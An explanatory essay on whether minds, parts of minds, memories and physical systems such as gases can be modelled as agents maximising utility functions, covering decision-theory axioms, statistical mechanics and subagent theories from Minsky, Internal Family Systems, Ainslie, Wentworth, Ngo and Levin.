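# Modelling minds as agents with utility functions, and the objection that thermodynamic processes are not agents

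## What does it mean to model something as an agent with a utility function?

Economists, philosophers and psychologists often model a mind as an agent that maximises a utility function. An agent here is a system that selects actions based on goals. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Some researchers also apply the model to parts of a mind, such as drives or memories, and some apply it to things without minds. They disagree about how broadly it can be applied before it becomes meaningless.

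Most people would say that a person choosing lunch at a food stall has a utility function, hesitate over a thermostat that switches the heating on whenever the room gets too cold, and deny that a gas has one when it escapes from a bottle and fills the room. Yet the gas ends up in one kind of state just as reliably as the thermostat does, and physicists can name a quantity, entropy, that rises until the gas reaches that state. To find a good reason to treat the gas differently, if there is one, we need to be precise about what a utility function is.

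### From preferences to numbers

Decision theory, the study of rational choice, starts from preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes preferring A to B as taking A to be more desirable or more worth choosing. Suppose the person at the stall prefers curry to a sandwich and a sandwich to soup. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 record that ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1. Either set of numbers gives an ordinal utility function, meaning that only the order of the numbers carries information.

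Ordinal utilities aren't enough when outcomes depend on chance, because comparing gambles involves averaging utilities, and averages are only meaningful if the gaps between the numbers are meaningful too. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one gamble gives even odds of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another gives even odds of outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, so the second gamble now looks better.

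Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, used lotteries to give the gaps a meaning. A lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. Its expected utility is the average utility of those outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

$$EU(L) = \sum_k p_k \, u(O_k)$$

Von Neumann and Morgenstern then worked out exactly which preferences over lotteries fit the pattern of always favouring the higher expected utility. There are four conditions, or axioms:

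- Completeness: for any two options, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A in the agent's eyes, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, there is some probability at which the agent is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble between A and C.
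- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then it stays so when the agent gets either one only with probability p, and gets the same third thing C the rest of the time.

They proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function's expected value ranks every lottery as the agent does. The function is unique up to scale and zero point. The only changes that preserve its ranking of lotteries are multiplying all the utilities by a positive number and adding a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

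In the lunch case, we can set the utility of soup at 0 and the utility of curry at 1. To find the utility of the sandwich, we offer the person a choice between a sandwich for certain and a gamble on curry or soup, and vary the odds until the person no longer prefers either. If this happens when the chance of curry is 0.8, the sandwich has utility 0.8, because the gamble's expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0. We can then predict other choices. If another stall has curry left on only 60% of days and soup otherwise, going there has an expected utility of 0.6, so the person should buy the sandwich. The prediction is the same if we set soup at 20 and curry at 70, which puts the sandwich at 60 and the trip to the other stall at 50. But a statement such as "the sandwich is worth 80% as much as the curry" depends on the scale, since 60 is about 86% of 70.

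Each axiom has critics. Many people would refuse any gamble between losing their life and gaining $10, however good the odds, which seems to violate continuity. The encyclopedia's answer is that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, despite the small risk of being killed. Completeness is harder to defend, because it isn't obvious that a reasonable person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent with circular preferences would accept one by one, although together they guarantee it a loss.

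People choosing lunch are rarely given the probabilities of the outcomes. Leonard Savage dealt with this in 1954 by starting from preferences among acts whose results depend on the state of the world, such as leaving home without an umbrella. If those preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, they determine both a utility function and a probability function that represents the agent's beliefs. The agent must rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including an "act" that results in a miserable wet walk whether or not it rains.

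Both theorems take a rich set of preferences as given and derive numbers from it. It is hard to say what would count as a thermostat choosing between 20 degrees for certain and a coin toss between 18 and 22. So a system like the thermostat or the gas can drive some quantity to a maximum without having a utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. To give it one, somebody first has to decide what its options are and which of its movements count as choosing between them.

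### A description of desires, or a summary of choices?

There is also a question about what the numbers stand for, even in the person's case. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, describe someone deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. Getting wet has a utility of −10 and exercise a utility of +5, and the chance of rain is 0.8. Walking is therefore worth −5 in the rain and +5 in the dry, or −3 on average, and the person walks only if the bus is worse than that. In this story the utilities exist before the choice and help to produce it. In the theorem everything runs the other way: the preferences come first, and a theorist builds the utilities to fit them. (Adlam and her co-authors grant that people seldom do such sums, and offer theirs as an idealisation.)

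Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, distinguishes two readings of utilities and degrees of belief. On the mentalistic reading, they are psychologically real. On the behaviouristic reading, they merely represent an agent's preferences, which economists often equate with choices. Philosophers typically adopt the mentalistic reading and economists the behaviouristic one. Okasha argues that the mentalistic reading is better for describing how agents decide, but that the behaviouristic reading is indispensable for working out how they ought to decide. Whether minds are agents with utility functions is a descriptive question, so on Okasha's view the mentalistic reading is the relevant one.

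*Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) makes the fullest case for mentalism. It responds to a 2008 paper by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who held that the whole content of an economic theory is what it implies about choices. Dietrich and List reply that this confuses the evidence for a theory with its subject. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Likewise, an economist might accept choices as the only evidence and still hold that they are evidence of the mental states that cause them. Dietrich and List also argue that scientists provisionally accept that electrons exist because their best theories require them. The best theories of economic choice require things that play the role of preferences and beliefs, so they conclude that economists should provisionally accept that those exist too.

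An example that Dietrich and List take from Amartya Sen shows that the dispute has practical consequences. A dinner guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one. When the large apple is gone, the same guest takes the small one. No ranking based only on the apples themselves fits both choices. The guest may be following a rule of politeness, seeking approval, or acting on complicated preferences about apples in company. These explanations differ in what goes on in the guest's head and in what the guest would do elsewhere, but they all predict the same choices at this table, so a theorist who looks only at those choices cannot tell them apart.

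Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends the economists' behavioural reading of preference without relying much on old-fashioned behaviourism. People usually explain actions by coarse desires, such as a desire to drink some coffee. A decision-theoretic preference has a far more detailed object, such as drinking coffee in the morning, on a day when one is not running late, with enough left for the flatmate. Thoma doubts that people have mental states that detailed, even when they act deliberately and for reasons. She argues that it is better to treat preferences as re-descriptions of choice and to infer the coarser desires from the pattern afterwards. This also lets one theory cover every consistent chooser, whatever its psychology. People choose by habit, on impulse, from duty and after long thought, and researchers have fruitfully applied decision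 theory to rats, pigeons and monkeys, whose psychology presumably differs from ours.

That generality appeals to economists, but it makes the gas harder to exclude. If a utility function is just a compact summary of consistent behaviour, it is unclear why pigeons should have one and gases should not. Thoma requires the chooser to respond consistently to what it believes or registers about its surroundings. A thermostat arguably registers the temperature, while a gas seems not to register anything. But the gas's molecules do respond to the walls, and explaining why that doesn't count would require a theory of what registering is. Completeness also becomes easier to satisfy. If whatever a system does counts as its preference, then a system that has to do something always has a preference.

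Mentalists may face this problem too. Dietrich and List rely on functionalism, the view that a state is a desire or a belief because of the role it plays. A reply to them, *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics*, argues that functionalist hypotheses amount to hypotheses about input–output dispositions, meaning which behaviour follows which circumstances. If that is right, a mentalist who wants to treat utilities as real without counting the gas as an agent has to say more about an agent's inner workings than that something in there plays the role of a preference. There is room to say more, because *Realism and representations in decision theory* discusses several variants of expected utility theory that determine exactly the same preferences but are not all psychologically equivalent. There may well be facts about a mind, then, that its preferences don't determine.

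The philosopher Daniel Dennett takes a position somewhere between the two readings. On his view, the intentional stance, it is right to ascribe beliefs and desires to a system when doing so predicts its behaviour well. All of these positions allow as-if descriptions, which fit a system's behaviour without implying that the system contains the states described. They differ over whether a person's utility function is ever more than such a description.

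### Whole minds, parts of minds and single mental states

The claim that the mind is an agent with a utility function is easy to confuse with two others. One is that a part of a mind is itself an agent. The other is that a single mental state, such as a desire or a memory, is an agent. Evidence for one of these claims can be irrelevant to the others.

The claim that a whole mind has a utility function is about how its preferences relate to one another. A person could satisfy all four axioms even if nothing inside their head had goals of its own. Conversely, a mind could be full of subagents (parts of a mind that are themselves modelled as agents with their own goals) and have no utility function overall. Suppose three subagents choose lunch by majority vote. From best to worst, the first ranks the options curry, sandwich, soup; the second ranks them sandwich, soup, curry; and the third ranks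 them soup, curry, sandwich. Curry beats the sandwich, the sandwich beats soup, and soup beats curry, each by two votes to one. Every subagent's ranking is consistent, but the person's preferences form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities also have no common unit across agents. Two people can have identical preferences over lotteries even if one loves the best option and the other finds it only the least bad. Likewise, the theorem doesn't fix how much of one subagent's utility is worth a unit of another's, so a model of a mind whose subagents bargain or compromise needs an extra assumption about how their utilities compare.

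The boldest claim is that a single mental state is an agent. In the usual model, a desire is an input that helps to set the numbers the agent maximises. Calling the desire an agent makes it the thing that does the maximising. Philosophers of action have come close to this for reasons unconnected with utility. On the standard theory of action, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes it, something a person does is an intentional action if the right desires, beliefs and intentions cause it in the right way. David Velleman objected in 1992 that a person can disown any of those states, in which case the person seems to have no part in what follows. He looked for an attitude that nobody can disown and that can therefore play the role of the agent, and he proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Alfred Mele replied that agents deliberate, decide and act, that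 a desire does none of these things, and that talk of a desire playing the agent's role is at best metaphorical.

Mele's reply is persuasive if "agent" means something that deliberates, but some people use the word more broadly. Adlam and colleagues cite the biologist Michael Levin, who argued in 2024 that even memories can count as agents. A traumatic memory, for example, can persist and spread in the brain despite a person's efforts to suppress it, much as a simple organism keeps itself intact. Adlam and colleagues also note that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard artificial intelligence textbook classes the thermostat as a "simple reflex agent", the lowest of several grades. They themselves define an agent much more narrowly, as something that builds a model of the world, uses it to evaluate the likely consequences of different actions, and can reliably perform the action with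 the highest expected utility. A thermostat doesn't meet this definition, and neither does a memory on any ordinary account of memory.

Whether memories count as agents therefore depends largely on what an author means by "agent". If self-maintenance or a reliable response is enough, memories easily qualify, and it is fair to ask what else does.

### What the gas maximises

Frigg and Werndl, in *Equilibrium in Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics*, begin with a gas confined by a wall to the left half of a container. When someone removes the wall, the gas spreads until it fills the container evenly. It is then in equilibrium, the state in which an undisturbed system no longer changes on the large scale. Its molecules keep moving, but its density and pressure stay constant. Statistical mechanics derives the behaviour of bulk matter from the motion of its molecules, and one of its central aims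 is to explain why systems approach equilibrium.

The key quantity is entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements fit what is known of a system. If we record only which half of its container each molecule is in, a toy gas of 100 molecules has exactly one arrangement with all 100 on the left and about 10²⁹ with 50 on each side. If the molecules move at random, the gas will spend nearly all its time close to an even split, because nearly all the arrangements are close to even. Physicists take the logarithm of such counts to get the entropy, so the evenly spread gas has high entropy and the bunched-up gas has low entropy. "Entropy" can also mean how spread out a probability distribution is. The two measures give practically the same value for a large system in equilibrium, but they can differ away from equilibrium.

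According to the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system does not decrease. For the toy gas, this is overwhelmingly likely, since the chance of finding all 100 molecules on the left at a given moment is about 1 in 10³⁰. A real roomful of gas has so many more molecules that nobody will ever see them all on one side.

Most things are not isolated, however. A container standing in a warm room exchanges heat with its surroundings, and for such cases physicists use thermodynamic free energy, which is energy minus temperature times entropy:

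$$F = E - TS$$

A system held at fixed temperature and volume settles where its free energy is lowest. When a thin gas spreads through a container at constant temperature, its energy hardly changes while its entropy rises, so its free energy falls. If one mole of gas doubles its volume at room temperature, its free energy falls by about 1,700 joules. Sometimes lowering a system's energy would also lower its entropy. In a tall column of air, molecules have less gravitational energy near the floor, but they can be arranged in more ways when spread over the full height. The air settles in between, denser at the bottom than at the top. A reader who knew no physics might well take this for a compromise between two goals.

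The objection to modelling minds as utility maximisers is that we can also fit utility functions to things nobody considers agents. An isolated gas moves towards the state of highest entropy, and a marble released in a bowl comes to rest at the lowest point, so we can describe each as maximising a utility function. If fitting such a function is enough to make something an agent, then calling a mind, a drive or a memory an agent tells us nothing about it. If agency requires something more, anyone who uses the model needs to explain what that is.

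## Which parts of a mind have been modelled as agents?

People often describe indecision as a conflict between parts of themselves. Someone who sleeps through an alarm may say that one part of them wanted to go running and another wanted to stay in bed. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have turned this way of talking into theories, but they mean very different things by "part", and only some of the parts they describe choose actions based on goals.

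### Parts without minds

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky set out one of the best-known theories in *The Society of Mind* (1986). In the *Prologue*, he proposes to build a mind out of many little parts, "each mindless by itself", which he calls agents. He uses the word in a weaker sense than decision theory does. In the *Glossary and Bibliography*, he defines an agent as any part or process of the mind that is simple enough to understand on its own, and an agency as a group of such parts, considered in terms of what they accomplish together.

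Minsky's example in the chapter *Conflict* is a child playing with blocks. An agent called Builder makes towers and another called Wrecker knocks them down, both under a higher-level agent, Play-with-Blocks. They conflict when the tower is high enough for Wrecker but not for Builder. No judge settles the conflict, and the longer it lasts, the weaker Play-with-Blocks becomes against rivals such as Play-with-Dolls. If the deadlock continues, it weakens Play as a whole, and then Eat or Sleep may take over and the child may leave the blocks. Minsky calls this the noncompromise principle: when two agencies conflict, it may be better to ignore both and give control to a third.

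This is not utility maximisation, because nothing in the scheme compares how good the finished tower would be with how good the crash would be. If a deadlock lasts long enough, both sides lose control, however good either outcome would be.

Some of Minsky's agencies have goals. A "difference-engine" contains a description of a desired state and acts to bring the present state closer to it. Minsky defines a goal as that description. By this definition, a person's agencies can have different goals without the person being aware of any of them. Builder would have a goal if it contained a description of a tower, but a lower-level agent that only closes the hand around a block would not have one.

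Agencies can also use one another without understanding how the others work. Minsky describes getting sleepy while working on a problem, then imagining that a rival, Professor Challenger, was about to solve it. This made him angry, which kept him awake. Kaj Sotala quotes the passage in *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (2019), an essay on how a mind with many parts can behave sensibly. Minsky's explanation is that Work used Anger to stop Sleep because it couldn't switch Sleep off directly. If it could, he argues, people would soon wear out their bodies.

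Minsky dismisses the idea of little people in the head, which names like these can suggest, as unproductive because it explains a person's behaviour by the behaviour of another person inside. Push Singh similarly warns in *Examining the Society of Mind* that a society of Minsky's agents is not much like a human community, because the agents are highly specialised while human beings are general-purpose.

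### Parts with personalities

Internal Family Systems (IFS), a form of psychotherapy that Richard Schwartz developed, gives the parts far more character. The IFS Institute's *Healing Interventions for Protective Systems* describes it as natural and healthy for a mind to have many parts. Practitioners sort the parts by role. Exiles carry the pain of past traumas. Managers run daily life in ways that keep that pain out of awareness. Firefighters react once an exile breaks through, for example by driving the person to drink. *Meaning-Making Narratives Within a Puzzle of Parts*, a study of the poet Sylvia Plath, also lists self-harm as a firefighter response. In this model, everyone also has a Self, which is not a part. It is calm and compassionate, and it "can and should lead", according to The Wright Initiative's *Internal family systems diagram*. No part is bad on this view, and the therapist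 helps each one find a less extreme role instead of trying to get rid of it.

A manager has a fear, a belief about what will happen and a tactic for preventing it, which makes it much closer to a decision theorist's agent than anything in Minsky's lower levels. In *Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems*, Ally, Tobiasz Veltz and colleagues (2026) describe parts more cautiously, as self-organising patterns that appear in emotions, motives, beliefs, fears and behaviour. They also studied 30 patients with post-traumatic stress disorder who enrolled in a 16-week online IFS programme. The 24 who completed the study had milder symptoms and more self-compassion afterwards, and spent less time on self-critical brooding.

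The study had no comparison group, so some of the patients might have improved anyway. But even a large controlled trial would provide little evidence about whether parts are agents. Recovery was associated with greater self-compassion and a greater ability to step back from one's own thoughts, and a person could plausibly gain both by talking to a part that is only a useful fiction.

IFS also has to explain how a mind with many parts produces one behaviour at a time, and Sotala borrows an explanation from neuroscience. In some models, many brain systems send competing "bids" for actions to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, and the strongest bid suppresses the others. In Sotala's example, set in Jurassic Park, a diner's hunger system is winning until two velociraptors burst in. The threat system's bid then takes over, and the diner runs. In this account, managers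 and firefighters are systems whose bids carry extra weight because the systems guard against outcomes that once seemed catastrophic.

Sotala argues that this weighting amounts to a rough expected utility calculation. Suppose refusing a request has a 90% chance of saving an evening, worth 5, and a 10% chance of causing a quarrel, which a protective part weights at −60. Refusing is then worth 4.5 − 6 = −1.5, so the person agrees to the request. To others, this can look like weakness of will. Sotala describes someone called Eric, who learned as a child that disagreement was unsafe and so says yes to everyone. A second protective part then develops and keeps him away from people who might ask for things, and a third makes him too exhausted to do what he has promised. The combination works to some extent, although no part planned it.

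The bidding model is a reasonable account of how a brain might choose between actions, but it doesn't require the bidders to have personalities. Sotala also treats the habit of checking a phone when bored as a subagent, while admitting that this is a drastic simplification. Such a habit is equivalent to one of Minsky's mindless parts.

### Interests that take turns

The psychiatrist George Ainslie divides the mind by time. Ainslie (2001), in *Breakdown of Will*, suggests that individuals resemble populations of bargaining agents more than chains of command. The bargainers are interests, each of which favours a particular reward and dominates at particular times. They arise from the way in which value shrinks with delay. On Ainslie's account, the present value of a reward is

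$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

where A is the amount, D is the delay and k measures impatience. Take k = 1 per day. A reward of 50 now is worth 50, and a reward of 100 in three days is worth 100/4 = 25, so the person takes the 50. Seen from ten days earlier, the 50 is worth 50/11, or about 4.5, and the 100 is worth 100/14, or about 7.1, so the person plans to wait for the 100. The order flips two days before the smaller reward arrives, when both are worth about 16.7.

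If value fell by a fixed percentage each day instead, the order would never change. At 20% a day, the 100 would be worth 51.2 when the 50 is available at once. Ten days earlier, the 100 would be worth about 5.5 and the 50 about 5.4.

A review of *Breakdown of Will* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of someone like the writer John Cheever, who plans in the morning for a productive evening but in the afternoon prefers a drink. The morning interest can't simply command the afternoon one. It has to make abstinence attractive to a person who will by then want the drink more.

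Ainslie thinks that people manage this by treating each choice as a precedent. Suppose the choice between 50 and 100 recurs every ten days, and the person makes it one day before the 50 is due. If they consider that choice alone, the 50 has a discounted value of 25 and the 100 only 20, so they take the 50. But if they believe that this choice will set the pattern for the next three, they compare four 50s, worth about 33.0 in total, with four 100s, worth about 33.5, and so they wait. The bargain is self-enforcing, because giving in once would be a reason to expect to give in again. It also depends on confidence, because a person who already expects to fail next time has only the present choice at stake and takes the 50.

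So the same person, offered the same rewards, may settle into either pattern. Ainslie, in *"Eyes Open" Self Control* (2012), accepts that the theory can't predict a unique set of preferences from incentives alone. He adds that the bargaining requires neither a separate faculty of will nor brain centres with incompatible goals. Ainslie's interests are agents only in a limited sense. They have aims and sometimes control behaviour, but the same machinery does the choosing in the morning and the afternoon, and only the distance to the reward changes.

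Economists have also used the word "self" loosely. In Fudenberg and Levine's *A Dual-Self Model of Impulse Control*, a long-run self can give up some utility to change the preferences of a short-run self, which then acts. Fudenberg and Levine find the language of multiple selves suggestive but hold that another interpretation fits the model equally well.

### A committee that must agree

The researcher John Wentworth arrived at subagents through decision theory. *Why Subagents?* (2019) starts from the money pump argument, according to which a system that doesn't waste resources must have preferences without cycles. Theorists often conclude that such a system maximises a utility function, but Wentworth objects that preferences without cycles can still leave some options unranked against each other.

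A person might prefer any topping to plain cheese pizza, and prefer pepperoni and mushrooms together to either alone. When choosing between pepperoni and mushrooms, this person prefers whichever is already on the plate. These preferences are incomplete, which violates the completeness axiom, because the person neither ranks the two toppings nor considers them equally good. Someone who considered them equally good would be willing to swap one for the other if the swap had no downside.

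We could still assign numbers consistent with every preference the person has, such as 0 for cheese, 1 for pepperoni, 2 for mushrooms and 3 for both. Wentworth calls this a weak utility function. But 2 for pepperoni and 1 for mushrooms would work equally well, and either assignment suggests a hidden preference between the toppings, when the person only prefers to keep whichever one they already have.

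Wentworth's alternative is a committee of two. One member wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. Each vetoes any trade that lowers its own utility. The committee therefore accepts an extra topping but rejects swapping one topping for the other, because the member who would lose its preferred topping vetoes the swap. Wentworth generalises this to any finite set of options, where a committee of utility maximisers with this veto rule can reproduce any preferences that contain no cycles. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension of the preferences, which is two in the pizza example.

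The same method handles preferences that depend on history. Suppose a traveller in New York prefers it to Boston after arriving from Washington, but prefers Boston after arriving from Philadelphia. No single ranking of cities fits these preferences. Wentworth splits "New York" into two states that look the same from outside but differ in a hidden variable, the route. The traveller's preferences over these fuller states are consistent but incomplete, so a committee can represent them. They are incomplete because the traveller can't get from "New York via Philadelphia" to "New York via Washington" and so never prefers one to the other.

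Wentworth's main real-world case is a financial market, where the hidden variable is who owns what. Suppose two investors, Ada and Ben, have 100 of wealth between them. Ada keeps 80% of her wealth in shares and Ben keeps 20% of his. Together they hold 65 in shares if Ada owns 75 of the 100, but only 35 if Ben does, even at the same prices. Economists say such a market has no representative agent, meaning no single utility function explains the behaviour of the whole market. The investors also wouldn't agree to move from one distribution of wealth to the other, since the one who stood to lose would refuse.

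The investors can still compensate each other. If an outside offer would earn Ada 8 and cost Ben 5, Ada can pay Ben 6, leaving both better off. An offer therefore passes the veto rule if some internal rearrangement would leave nobody worse off.

Human behaviour also depends heavily on history, so Wentworth suggests that a person approximates a committee of utility maximisers more closely than a single one. If someone could one day compute a person's preferences from a complete map of the brain's connections, Wentworth would bet on finding several optimisers negotiating with one another. The theorem, however, covers only choices without uncertainty. Wentworth left the extension to probabilities as a conjecture. (Whether others can exploit an agent with incomplete preferences is a separate dispute.)

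### What a missing preference can't reveal

The committee theorem describes which behaviour a committee could produce, but it can't show that a committee produced it. The pizza eater might behave in exactly the same way by following one simple rule: "never give up a topping I already have".

Even if there were a committee inside, you couldn't tell from the behaviour what its members wanted. The two committees in the table have different utilities but accept and refuse exactly the same trades.

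| Pizza | Pepperoni-lover | Mushroom-lover | Ana | Bo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Mushrooms | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The pepperoni-lover and the mushroom-lover each care about one topping, whereas Ana and Bo each like both toppings and disagree only about which is better. We therefore cannot tell from the trades alone whether the eater has a part that cares only about pepperoni.

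Machines without aims can fit the theorem too. One example is a pair of ratchets, toothed wheels that can turn forwards but not backwards, each with one click left to go. The pair can move from no clicks to one, and from one to two, but it can never exchange a click on the left wheel for a click on the right. If we treat a click as a topping, the ratchets allow the same moves as the pizza eater. We can then assign each wheel a utility function and a veto, although nobody would conclude that the wheels were negotiating.

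Wentworth's defenders can partly answer this by pointing out that the theorem doesn't apply to everything, because it requires an absence of cycles. They also argue that a brain with subagents would be easier to evolve. If the parts are consistent maximisers under a veto rule, changing the mix of parts never produces wasteful cycles, whereas a random change to some other design probably would. This is a reason to look for subagents in brains, but it assumes that evolution mainly selected against cycles and that brains use something like a veto. A majority vote among consistent subagents can produce cycles, as in the example of the three lunch voters, and bidding in the basal ganglia looks more like a contest of strength than a search for unanimous consent.

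### Agents made of agents

If some parts of a mind are agents, the same theory should ideally describe the parts and the whole. Jan Kulveit argues in *Hierarchical Agency* that researchers lack good mathematics for this. One requirement Kulveit gives is that the objects at every level should be of the same type. A theory in which agents vote to produce a contract doesn't meet this requirement, because a contract isn't an agent. Expected utility theory has a similar difficulty, since a group voting on lunch has no utility function even though each voter has one.

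In 2025 the researcher Richard Ngo proposed coalitional agency, a "scale-free" theory, meaning one that applies equally to parts of a mind, persons and groups. It defines an agent as a set of subagents that cooperate well enough to act together, and each subagent may itself be a coalition. The usual picture instead describes an agent as having beliefs and goals that explain its actions. One argument for the proposal is that a mind facing unfamiliar problems has to invent new concepts, and that a mind with several semi-independent parts will be more robust when one way of thinking fails.

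It is hard to specify how the members reach decisions. Adding up their utilities and maximising the total would give the coalition a utility function of its own, but subagents' utilities have no common unit. A member that doubled all the utilities it reported would get its way more often, and the exaggeration could not be detected from its ranking of options. A rule that resists this kind of cheating, or treats members fairly, may not make the coalition a utility maximiser.

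Suppose a coalition judges each option by multiplying its two members' expected utilities. Option X gives the first member 1 and the second 0, and option Y does the reverse. Both products are 0, so the coalition is indifferent between X and Y. A coin toss between them gives each member an expected utility of 0.5. The product is then 0.25, so the coalition prefers the toss to either option. That violates the independence axiom, which implies that a gamble between two equally good options is as good as each of them.

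Critics argue that a mind made up of several agents could be unstable. Its members could agree to pick a leader at random, and the mind would then maximise the leader's utility function like any ordinary agent. Ngo replies that the members would usually do better by compromising. If a compromise gave each of two members a utility of 0.8, neither should accept a draw with an expected utility of 0.5. This reply seems right when good compromises exist, but it doesn't help when the members' aims are directly opposed.

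The theory is still a sketch. Ngo complains on his research programme's page, *Richard Ngo*, that existing frameworks deal poorly with agents that model one another, threaten one another or merge. One project there treats a person's past, present and future selves as players whose interests partly conflict, which is close to Ainslie's picture. The proposal gives researchers a way to describe coalitions of agents, but they would still need separate evidence that a given mind is such a coalition.

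### Can a memory be an agent?

Levin (2024) takes the idea furthest by applying it to memories. *Self-Improvising Memory* begins with the observation that living things keep memories by reinterpreting them. A caterpillar that has learned to find leaves by a colour cue turns into a butterfly with a largely rebuilt brain, a different body and no interest in leaves, yet some learning survives. Instructions for moving a caterpillar's muscles would be useless to a butterfly, so Levin argues that something more general must survive, such as a link between the colour and food.

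Levin then questions the line between passive data and the mind that uses it, borrowing William James's phrase "thoughts are thinkers". He suggests that memories may help shape the mind that will later recall them, and so create the conditions for their own survival. A brooding thought, for example, might make a person notice more reasons to brood. Levin places such patterns on a continuum from fleeting thoughts to intrusive ones, then to the separate personalities of dissociative disorders, and then to ordinary minds. He points out that a person is also a temporary pattern that maintains itself.

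*Notes on Compositional Agency* gives one reading of Levin on which the claim that memories are agents is partly metaphor. On this reading, agency comes in degrees, with no sharp boundary between agents and other things, and the parts of any system have slightly less agency than the whole. This makes the claim about memories less startling but also less informative. If agency shrinks by small steps from wholes to their parts, even molecules may have a trace of it, and we would want to know how much a memory has.

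Some of Levin's own evidence suggests that memories have little agency. He describes how David Glanzman's group injected extracts from trained sea slugs into untrained ones. The extracts changed the recipients' behaviour, even though the researchers put them only in the general area of the relevant nerves. Levin infers that the recipient's nervous system must work out what the material means. He compares stored memories to prompts and says that much of the hard work lies in interpreting them. If so, the active party is the animal that interprets the memory. Levin also says that an observer must act differently depending on how it interprets the signals it receives, so photographic film is not an observer. An intrusive memory persists, but to meet that standard it would also have to respond to its circumstances in a way that served some end of its own.

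Levin says he has stated the strongest version of these ideas to see how far they could go, and that a more moderate version may prove more useful.

### One mind with conflicting preferences

Critics of subagents offer a simpler explanation of inner conflict. On their view, a mind is a single process with many preferences, some of which conflict, and behaviour results from their combined effect. They can explain why someone works on Monday and not on Tuesday without treating ambition and laziness as separate agents.

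These critics can also explain why subagent models appeal to people. An actor who puts on a mask may find it easy to play a whole character, because the mask brings out some preferences and suppresses the rest. Talking to a "part" in therapy might work the same way, by bringing out wishes that usually go unnoticed among stronger ones. The critics compare subagents to epicycles, the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to the planets' orbits. Epicycles were convenient and gave good predictions, even though the planets didn't follow them.

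A related objection is that parts of the brain can be specialised without being agents. The circuits that detect edges in a visual scene do a distinct job, but nothing about that job requires goals or plans. Critics who make this objection accept that a human mind can be modelled as several agents, but deny that the model is very useful. The model can also lead to a regress. If we explain a person's indecision as a disagreement between two agents, and one of those agents is itself undecided, we must either divide it again or admit that a single agent can have mixed preferences. If a subagent can have them, it is hard to see why a whole person can't.

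The single-process view also has a weakness, since a single process with interlocking preferences is no easier to inspect than a group of subagents. It is the better model when we know only that someone's wishes conflict. Subagents become useful when the parts of a mind differ in more than their preferences.

### More than a label

To count as an agent, a part of a mind would need its own information, meaning that it registered something the rest of the mind lacked or used differently. It would also need an aim, which it would pursue by new methods when the old ones stopped working. Finally, it would need some control over behaviour, because otherwise its aim would have no effect.

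Split-brain patients are a good test case. Surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of their brains. Levin describes how a patient's left hand may make movements that surprise the speaking half, which then invents a reason for them. The two halves hold separate information, and the silent half controls a hand. Whether the silent half also has its own aims depends on what the hand does when something gets in its way.

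Ainslie's interests fit the description of an agent less well when it comes to information. A person who wants a drink in the afternoon still remembers the morning's plan, and wants the drink because it is now closer. Memories hold information and influence behaviour, but Levin gives no example of a memory switching methods to reach a goal.

Sotala draws on a distinction between goal-directed control, in which an animal chooses by the outcomes it predicts, and habitual control, in which a cue triggers a learned response. Removing everything interesting from someone's phone would test which kind of control is behind their habit of checking it when bored. If they still reach for the phone week after week, the habit is a response to a cue. If they soon pick up a magazine instead, something in them wanted distraction and was using the phone to get it. Even then, the aim might belong to the whole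 person rather than to a part of them.

Asking people about their parts is a weaker test. In another of Levin's examples, doctors stimulated a patient's brain with an electrode, which made the patient laugh, and the patient explained that they had thought of a joke. If people can sincerely give false reasons for their own laughter, a sincere report of what an inner manager fears isn't strong evidence that the manager exists.

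## Can every physical process be described as maximising utility?

Every physical process can be described as maximising utility if we may choose the utility function after seeing what the process does. For a rock lying in a box in an otherwise empty universe, we can assign utility 1 to the history in which the rock stays exactly where it is and 0 to every other history. The rock then maximises utility by lying still. We can call this a tailored utility function. We can also use a constant utility function, which assigns the same utility, say 5, to every possible history. Lying still then maximises utility, but so would rolling around or exploding.

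Neither construction uses any fact about rocks. In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, the research group AI Impacts says that whatever an agent has done, it could have had a tailored utility function that ranks that history above all others. In an online argument about thermostats, a sceptic offered a tailored function for the whole universe, which gives utility 1 to the universe as it is and 0 to every alternative.

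These constructions are easy because they assign utilities to whole histories. If utility can depend only on a system's present state, and a maximiser's utility must keep rising until the system stops, then the hour hand of a clock is not a maximiser. It moves from 12 to 4 to 8 and back to 12, and no function of its position can keep rising around a cycle. We could fit the movement by letting the utilities change with the hand's position, so that 4 is best when the hand is at 12 and 8 is best when it is at 4, but then no single ranking of positions would explain it.

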